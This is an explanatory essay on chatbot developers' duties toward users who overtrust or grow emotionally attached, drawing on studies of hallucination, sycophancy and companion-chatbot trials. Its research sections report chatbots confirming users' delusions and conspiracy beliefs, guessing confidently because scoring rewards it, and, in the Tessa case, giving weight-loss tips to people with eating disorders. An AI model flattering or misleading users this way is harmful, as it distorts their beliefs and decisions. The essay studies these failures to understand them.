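# What AI developers owe users who overtrust or grow attached to their systems

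## Trust, reliance and attachment: the basic ideas

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use chatbots to look up facts, write code, draft letters and talk through problems such as a diagnosis or a divorce. Some users trust the answers more than the program's accuracy warrants, and act on false ones. Some grow fond of the program and feel distress when its developer changes it or shuts it down. The question of what developers owe these users covers what they disclose, how they pace conversations, and how they design and train the product. Engineers and psychologists studied excessive trust in machines for decades before modern chatbots existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Attachment to conversational programs dates back to 1966.

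### How developers make a chatbot

Modern chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that come next in the text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and much of that work is preference training, in which human raters pick the answer they like best from several answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the picks directly. Others replace the paid raters with ratings from ordinary users or another AI model. All these methods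 move the chatbot towards the answers its judges prefer, which overlap with the true answers but are not always the same, and this difference can also produce flattery.

Neither training stage makes wrong answers sound different from right ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining would produce errors even if the training text contained none. A model can learn spelling from enough text because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so if a person's birthday appears once in the text, or never, the model can only produce a plausible date. The researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to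 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is old by now, but the argument also covers models that reason at length or search the web. A sentence with a false date is as fluent as one with a true date, because the model learned grammar from all of the text and the date from almost none of it.

Post-training could in principle teach a chatbot to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not because of how models are scored. Most standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. Users respond to confident wording too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident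 language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on emphatically worded answers about 65% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. So some of the confidence in a wrong answer comes from what developers chose to reward, which they could change.

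### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The vocabulary for the user's side of the problem comes from research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for the neglect of automation that would have helped. They called it "abuse" when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects human performance, and argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Their argument, which predates chatbots, puts some of the responsibility for a user's overreliance on the people who built the system.

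*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) supplied the definitions that researchers now apply to chatbots. Trust is the attitude that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on what a system says or does. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, a tired operator may follow a system she doubts because checking takes too long, and another may trust a system but not bother to switch it on.

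Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual chance of being right. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

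Overreliance is the behaviour that overtrust tends to produce. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as adopting a wrong output or delegating a decision that the user should not have delegated. One of its examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up. A narrower definition, the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts, is more practical for measurement.

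Well-calibrated trust must be more than right on average. Lee and See add that good trust must reflect differences between a system's functions and between moments. For example, a chatbot might be nearly perfect at spelling and poor at obscure birthdays. A user who is 80% confident in every answer might be right on average, but too doubtful about the spelling and too trusting about the birthdays. People do adjust their trust, but not always in response to reliability. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This caution is sensible, but it isn't calibration, because how much someone needs an answer doesn't affect how likely it is to be true. Higher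 stakes are a reason to check more before acting, which is a change in reliance.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| All answers | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Her overreliance is 17 out of 20, or 85%. She also rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, or 5%.

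The overall acceptance rate doesn't show how often users accept wrong answers. A company that logged only acceptances would see 93%, the weighted average 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85%, and might read it as healthy confidence in a good product. Right answers dominate this average because there are four times as many of them. Out of 100 answers, the same 93 acceptances could include as few as 13 of the 20 wrong ones, an overreliance of 65%, or all 20, an overreliance of 100%.

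Her own scrutiny doesn't help her either. If she had accepted every answer, she would have made 20 mistakes. Instead she makes 21, because she accepts 17 wrong answers and rejects 4 correct ones. This total counts both kinds of mistake equally, though often one is worse than the other. Acting on a wrong drug dose is far worse than looking up a correct one twice. Still, any measure that makes people more suspicious of every answer will reduce the number of wrong answers they accept and increase the number of correct ones they reject, so a fair test of it has to count both.

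If the model improves until 95 answers in 100 are right and the user keeps her habits, her overreliance is still 85%, but she accepts about 4 wrong answers instead of 17. That count is closer to the harm she suffers than the percentage, which describes how she treats errors. A developer can lower the count by making the model more accurate, even if users become no more careful.

Numbers like these don't show how she reached her decisions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes outcome-based measures because they cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. She may have checked some of the 17 against a source that was also wrong. The calculation also requires known correct answers, which nobody has for questions like whether to leave a husband or a job. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people take such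 questions to chatbots too.

### Believing that it cares

Users can overtrust a system by overestimating its reliability, but also by crediting it with goodwill it does not have. Lee and See separate trust based on a machine's performance (what it does and how well) from trust based on its purpose (why it exists). In trust between people, purpose corresponds to benevolence. They quote the sociologist Bernard Barber, for whom trust could mean expecting someone to be competent or expecting them to put our interests above their own. A lawyer who takes a chatbot's invented case for a real one has overestimated its reliability. Someone who believes that a companion app misses her when she is away, or that it would never nudge her towards a paid upgrade, has overestimated its goodwill.

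A user can believe that a chatbot is accurate without believing that it cares about her, or the reverse. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their answer. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. The advice actually came from earlier participants, and feelings have little bearing on a population quiz, so the result might differ for a decision such as whether to confide a secret. The study also measured belief that ChatGPT has feelings, which is not quite the same as belief that it cares. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt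 that correcting a user's view of a chatbot's accuracy will also correct her view of its affection for her.

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the classic case of a program that people took for a sympathetic listener. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained in full how it worked, hoping to dispel the magic. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence according to a template and put pieces of it into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", discard the opening, and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a remark that fitted anything or reused something from earlier. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly act as though he knows nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and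 the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and insight they attributed to it were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told the story in 1967 and again in 1976, and it has become the field's founding anecdote, though it rests on his recollection of one person. David Berry, in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), writes that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the published sample dialogue, and that archive copies suggest someone tidied that dialogue before publication. Berry still thinks it is clear that the secretary did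 use the system.

Psychologists have offered more general reasons for what she did. Madeline Reinecke, an Oxford researcher, argues in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that people detect agents too readily. In a famous experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes, and all but one described the shapes as characters that fought, chased or tried to escape. One conjecture is that this habit was once useful because it is safer to mistake wind in the grass for a predator than to mistake a predator for wind. Reinecke also points out that even babies treat communication as a sign of an agent, which is more directly relevant to chatbots because language is what they produce best.

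The reaction may weaken as a technology grows familiar. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people automatically respond to computers as if they were human. In one test, students rated a computer tutor more kindly when they filled in the questionnaire on the tutor's own machine than when they used an identical one next door. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated that test with 132 people, against 10 per group in the original, and found no such politeness. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs only with new technology and will fade for chatbots too. Chatbots may differ, though, because most call themselves "I" and use emotional language, and the tutor in both studies did neither. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants who wanted more social connection at the start saw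 more humanity in a chatbot after one, two and three weeks, but lonelier participants did not. People in the comparison group attributed mental states even to a word game. Three weeks is short compared with the three decades between the original test and Heyselaar's, so it is still unclear whether the reaction to chatbots will fade with familiarity.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a system, and distress at losing access is one sign of it. It becomes emotional dependence when it displaces other people or activities, or when the user cannot easily give up the system. A companion chatbot is one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whether or not anyone sells it for that purpose. Neither attachment nor dependence requires a false belief about the system. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a computer program, and a person can miss a chatbot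 while knowing exactly what it is.

### Who the developer is

Two companies often make a single chatbot. The model developer trains the language model, and the operator pays for access to it and builds an app that uses it. The operator writes the standing instructions that give the chatbot its name, personality and tone. It also decides what the app discloses, whether the app messages users after a day's silence, how long a session can run and what costs extra. Users may never learn that two companies made the character they talk to. Some companies do both jobs and hold both sets of responsibilities.

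For any given duty, the developer is the company that controls the relevant feature. Only the model developer can change what preference training rewarded. The operator decides whether to send a lonely user a midnight reminder to come back, though the model developer can forbid such reminders in its terms of use. Both companies can control other features. Reinecke holds developers responsible for choices such as whether a chatbot calls itself "I"; the model developer sets that habit in training, and the operator can often override it with a line of instructions. If the model developer retires a model, the operator's users may lose a character they were attached to, and the operator may have had no say in the decision.

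## How common overtrust and attachment are, and what they do

Nobody has measured how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers in everyday use, because that would mean knowing which of millions of answers were wrong. Saved conversations show only what users type after reading an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, drawn from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had posted publicly or agreed to share with researchers. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model labelled each of these replies as checking if the user asked for a source or confirmation, challenging if the user disputed or corrected the answer, and accepting if the user simply carried on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

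The other 71.3% does not measure overreliance, because many of those answers were presumably right and needed no questioning, and some users may have looked them up elsewhere without telling the chatbot. The sample also leaves out everyone who read an answer and left, whether they believed it or gave up on it. Typing a question doesn't always protect the user either, since the question goes back to the system that made the claim. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports an experiment in which 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had primed with plausible errors. Some of the participants who relied on the chatbot most hesitated over a false statement and asked about it, but then used the statement anyway.

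Questioning was also uneven. Among conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, in the most sceptical tenth, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%), perhaps because people can find errors in code by running it, and writing has no similar test. The answers gave people little to inspect. By Biswas and Lin's count, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. Their method for spotting appeals to authority was right only about two-thirds of the time, but even after a correction for this, such appeals outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1. The correction does not account for links that may have been lost from the saved records.

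### Conversations that may mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025, looking for ones in which the chatbot might be harming its user. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of distortion and illustrates them with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which distorts her beliefs about reality. It could avoid misleading her about the facts but press her into ranking economic needs above the forest, against her own values, which distorts her value judgment. Or she could see the facts clearly and care about the forest, but ask the assistant to write her public comment because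 she is short of time. If she submits a comment that misstates her position, her action is distorted.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential for distorted beliefs was severe if, for example, the assistant had confirmed a delusion or made up information. More than 95% of the grades were within one step of human grades.

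Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. This search covered conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the 0.048% is not a share of the 0.076%. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and came back to say "it wasn't me".

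These rates depend heavily on what people use the product for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health. For software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, the figure was below 1%. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters would probably have a higher overall rate than Claude. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

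Distorted beliefs most often came from sycophancy, in which the assistant agreed with something the user already suspected. They rarely came from the assistant making things up. Typically the user asked for confirmation, got it, and came back with a larger version of the same belief. The beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which neither the user nor the chatbot could look up. So even if a developer eliminated fabrications such as false dates and invented court cases, much of this problem would remain.

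In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it were rated well below average. Users marked down the harm they noticed, and someone with a new false belief does not notice it. This matters to any developer who uses such ratings in preference training. The evidence is limited, however, because each rating covers a whole conversation, only some users leave one, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

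Transcripts have other limits. The researchers saw each conversation on its own. If a woman left her husband on Claude's advice, regretted it a year later and never told Claude, the study would not count her as harmed. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low. The figures could also be too high, because when cases are this rare, even a few false positives from the classifier can inflate the count. The most serious limit is the lack of a comparison group. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might have become just as certain by talking to a friend or reading web forums. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to explain the paper's finding that signs of distortion became more common in rated conversations during 2025. The cause may be a change in the models, in who leaves ratings, or in how willing those people are to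 confide.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the more attached a user seemed, the more often there was potential for distorted beliefs, and the more often that potential had turned into actual distortion. Attached users may question less, or people in crisis may be prone to both attachment and distorted beliefs. An experiment is needed to work out what warmth itself does to people.

### An experiment that varied warmth by degrees

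In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report two trials with a total of 3,532 British adults. They wanted to control a chatbot's warmth precisely. Written instructions were not reliable enough, because a user can undo them by saying "act more like a tool", so the researchers changed the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that made the model more companionable when added to those internal numbers and more formal when subtracted from them. A multiplier, λ, set the strength.

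Participants talked to one of five versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual. Versions below 0 were impersonal, while those above 0 were "relationship-seeking", which meant they joked, described feelings, claimed experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user. In the larger trial, 2,026 people talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned these participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and gave some of the models a memory of earlier chats. In the smaller trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

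After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. Preference training usually relies on short tests, and a one-day test of these models would have shown nearly three times the engagement advantage that remained after a month.

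Meanwhile, participants grew sadder when the conversations ended, a feeling the researchers asked about each week and called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose with every version, by about 2 points a week, but faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily deepening bond. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also faster with the warm versions.

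Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from research on motivation between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. The researchers measured liking by ratings of appeal and wanting by separation distress, and sorted participants by whether each went up or down.

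| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The paper treats the 23.4% of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less as showing early signs of dependency. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, independently of the other. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. For every 20 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the researchers compared warm chats about personal matters with cold chats about politics, the difference was one more person in every 12.

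Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did so after a month of chats, compared with 28% after a single conversation. Warm versions did not get more goodbyes than cold ones on average, partly because the coldest version got a surprising number. The researchers suspect people were curious how it would respond. Those who said goodbye to it were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

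Appeal and attachment rose as λ increased from the cold end, peaked at about 0.5 and fell again at 1, where the model's gushing seems to have put people off. To see where commercial products fall on this curve, the researchers had another model score 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth. Warmth had increased each year, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.27. That is a little below the peak, so making such a model slightly warmer would probably have increased attachment. People can grow most attached to a model whose personality nobody finds excessive. Newer models may fall elsewhere on the curve.

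None of this made people measurably better or worse off. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing before and after the month, and the warm and cold groups finished with almost the same scores. The margins of error rule out an average difference much above a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, so the trial was large enough to detect a modest benefit. Warm versions did improve people's mood immediately after a chat, by about 3 points, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with the single-conversation trial, the politics group seems to have improved while the personal group stayed the same. The researchers call this an opportunity cost, but participants were not randomly assigned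 between the two trials.

After the month, those with a warm version were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, and 11 points more inclined to say that they seem conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still doubted that AI is conscious, but the result suggests that the same design choice can lead to both attachment and overtrust.

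The trial has two main limits as a guide to ordinary use. The researchers paid people to come back, so their attendance doesn't measure craving. Participants also used the AI for only five to ten minutes a day, while some users spend hours. People who already used AI heavily reported separation distress 11 points higher than those who had rarely or never used it, but the trial cannot show whether heavy use caused the difference.

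### How many people are attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated from the company's own data that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Sharma and colleagues put weekly users at over 800 million in that period, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to attachment in general. Someone who would merely miss ChatGPT would not count.

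OpenAI warned that such estimates could change substantially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 15 users in 10,000 are attached in this sense, and that a detector finds all 15 but also wrongly flags 1 in 200 of the others. It would flag about 65 people, about 50 of them wrongly. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss some of the 15.

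Surveys produce far higher figures because they ask about something much broader. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues gave participants before their larger trial, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Most of that third used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and just 5% had used one designed for companionship. Rules that apply only to products sold as companions would therefore miss most of this use.

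In the largest recent survey of young people, Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Most companion users did not rate the relationship very highly. The most common rating in most countries was "medium", though almost half of the Australians with an AI companion called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

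American surveys give different estimates of how many adults use AI for emotional or social purposes. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found significant emotional or social use among 27% of adults who use the internet. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Much of the difference could come from wording. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a breakup might say yes to "emotional support" and no to "companionship".

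Questionnaires about dependence give some of the highest rates. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study in which 76% of 1,000 users scored as lightly to moderately dependent.

| Source | People | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Daily use for company or support | 4% |
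| Surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues | US adults | Use for companionship | 4% |
| Elon University | US adults online | Significant emotional or social use | 27% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Any use for company or support in the past year | 33% |
| Study in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* | Chatbot users | Light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire | 76% |

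The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 500, but they don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Using a chatbot for company is common among young people and not rare among adults. Attachment strong enough to crowd out the rest of someone's life appears to be rare, but it could still affect more than a million people. The table has no figure for the ordinary fondness in between, felt by users who would be upset to lose the product.

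### Loneliness and relief

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that young people's wellbeing had more to do with safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than with their habits online, so these factors could plausibly explain both. AI had not replaced friends for most of those surveyed, since about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person.

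A four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI came closer to testing cause and effect by randomly assigning 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, with which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, people who used the chatbot heavily or expressively tended to report more loneliness and emotional reliance, while others seemed to get short-term relief or companionship.

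The trial's finding about heavy use does not prove that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned the version of the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Lonely people may have talked more, so on this point the trial has the same weakness as a survey. Kirk and colleagues avoided that problem in their larger trial by giving everyone the same short schedule, but this meant they could not test heavy use. Neither trial shows the effect of spending several hours a day with a chatbot instead of doing something else.

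Many users say that chatbots help them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes students who felt supported and less lonely after using a chatbot built on GPT-3, even though it was presented to them as a study aid or support tool, not a friend. In interviews and forum posts, people say they value companion chatbots for venting, practising conversation and coping with stress. *Human 2.0?*, another review, describes a study of the companion app Replika that combined forum posts with interviews of 21 users. Users reported that AI friends eased loneliness and were always available, but also that the apps could become addictive.

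These accounts deserve some weight, because a lonely person is a good judge of whether she felt better last night. But they come largely from people who chose a chatbot and kept using it, and few of the studies can show how the same people would have felt without one. In the randomised evidence from Kirk and colleagues, mood improved after each warm chat but questionnaires a month later showed no gain, which suggests that the relief is real but brief. These results are averages over the general population, so a large benefit to a few people, such as a housebound widower with nobody to call, could have been offset by harm to a few others.

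In the British trial, participants who had poorer social lives at the start found their chatbot slightly less engaging than others did, yet ended up wanting more AI companionship in future. A developer who looked only at how often these users came back could wrongly conclude that they were satisfied.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about whether to call users' dependence on chatbots attachment, addiction or something else. A research summary from Harvard calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they reply immediately, affirm users consistently and carry little risk of rejection. It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction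 that could contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their viewpoint article offers a way to organise clinical observations but does not test whether the addiction exists.

There is good evidence that some users feel distress when they lose access to a chatbot, which is attachment in the loose sense. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. The posters described guilt, obligation and grief over companions they knew were artificial, including when a company changed the product. Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, the sample illustrates these feelings but doesn't measure how common they are.

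Psychologists who study children and couples usually reserve "attachment" for a lasting bond with a particular figure whom a person turns to for safety and whom a substitute cannot easily replace. Four weeks of brief, paid chats cannot demonstrate such a bond, and sadness at saying goodbye is at most one sign of it. Some researchers also doubt that a bond with something that has no experiences can count as attachment. They prefer "parasocial", the term for a fan's one-sided closeness to a celebrity. Their critics reply that a chatbot, unlike a celebrity, can remember what a user said yesterday and respond to it. Namvarpour and colleagues find no settled term in the literature. More data on users could show whether people treat chatbots as a source of safety, but not whether attachment requires the other party to have experiences.

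Addiction depends more on facts about the user. It usually requires that someone has lost control over a habit and continues it despite serious harm. In a study of Reddit posts reported by The Brighter Side of News' *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, one person wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." The researchers found posts that matched standard components of behavioural addiction, such as withdrawal, relapse and conflict with daily life, but noted that chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. Survey researchers have also built scales with questions about failed attempts to cut back. People who are anxious in their relationships scored higher on one of these scales, according to PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*.

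But some people will score high on a scale modelled on addiction whether or not they have a disorder. The British trial fits the addiction model only in part. Wanting separated from liking in some participants, as in addiction, but the highest level of warmth produced less attachment than a moderate level, whereas a larger dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse. The researchers also found no harm on average, only a lack of benefit. They suggest the more likely danger is that time with a chatbot displaces sleep, exercise or time with friends.

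Hours of use alone also cannot show whether someone relies on a system too much. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment for one person, occasional reassurance for another, and a main way of coping with distress for a third. Nguyen and colleagues explain that reliance on a system for facts becomes overreliance when its answer is wrong, but that the line is harder to draw for comfort, which has no wrong answers. They therefore propose judging reliance by its character, and calling it excessive when it becomes compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens the user's ability to decide for herself.

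Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI. Annotators looked separately for behaviours linked to overreliance and for visible harm, such as damage to the user's other relationships. They found at least one such behaviour in 72 conversations and harm in 12. The behaviours appeared in about one user message in ten, scattered through otherwise ordinary talk. The donors were volunteers and much harm would never show up in a chat log, so neither number is a reliable estimate for companion users in general. Still, a developer that treated every sign of reliance as an emergency would have intervened in far more of these conversations than showed visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest responding to behaviours that recur and combine, such as when a user keeps asking the chatbot to make her decisions and also says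 she has nobody else.

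## Why developers might owe these users a special duty

Overtrust and attachment among users do not by themselves show that a developer owes those users anything. People trust horoscopes and cry when they scrap an old car, and few would blame the car's maker. Every seller has ordinary duties, such as describing the goods honestly and not selling ones that catch fire. A special duty would ask more of chatbot developers than that, so the argument for it has to point to something that the car maker's position lacks. It has five premises:

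1. Developers can foresee that some users will overtrust their chatbots or grow attached to them.
2. Developers' own choices contribute to this.
3. Developers know more than users about how a chatbot affects people, and can watch and change it after release.
4. Developers profit from the overtrust or the attachment.
5. Users cannot easily protect themselves.

Not every duty needs all five. Anyone who can foresee and prevent a harm has a reason to prevent it, whether or not they profit. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice's Broom* describes how the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa in 2023. Within days, Tessa was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders. The charity was answerable for that even if it gained nothing. Profit matters more for the stronger conclusion that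 a developer must put the user's interests ahead of its own.

### Testing the premises

Developers can foresee that some users will grow attached to their chatbots. Weizenbaum described in the 1960s how people confided in a simple program, and OpenAI now estimates how many of its users show signs of heightened attachment. But nobody can predict what a chatbot will say in one of millions of conversations, or which user will react badly. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) answer in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that a company needs to foresee only the kind of harm. Similarly, an engineer who designs a road with a blind bend can foresee crashes there without knowing which drivers will crash. Their modest standard is that people have a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person would expect to contribute to harm. Voinea and colleagues accept that chatbots will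 also cause some harms that nobody could have foreseen, which the duty doesn't cover.

A sceptic could say that attachment comes from human nature rather than the product, since users write half of every conversation and people see characters even in moving shapes. Researchers also disagree about how much of it developers intend. *Emotional Reliance on AI* (Cheong, Chen and colleagues) describes a 2025 workshop at which thirteen researchers sorted the features that lead people to rely emotionally on chatbots by whether developers intended them. The participants thought that developers intended most of the visible behaviours, such as instant replies and an even temper. They saw most of the technical causes, including preference training, as by-products of other aims, and placed engagement maximisation near the line between intended and unintended.

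Whether a developer intended a side effect matters less if the developer knows about it and leaves it in. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants a warmer chatbot, so their extra sadness at parting came from a setting that a developer controls rather than from human nature.

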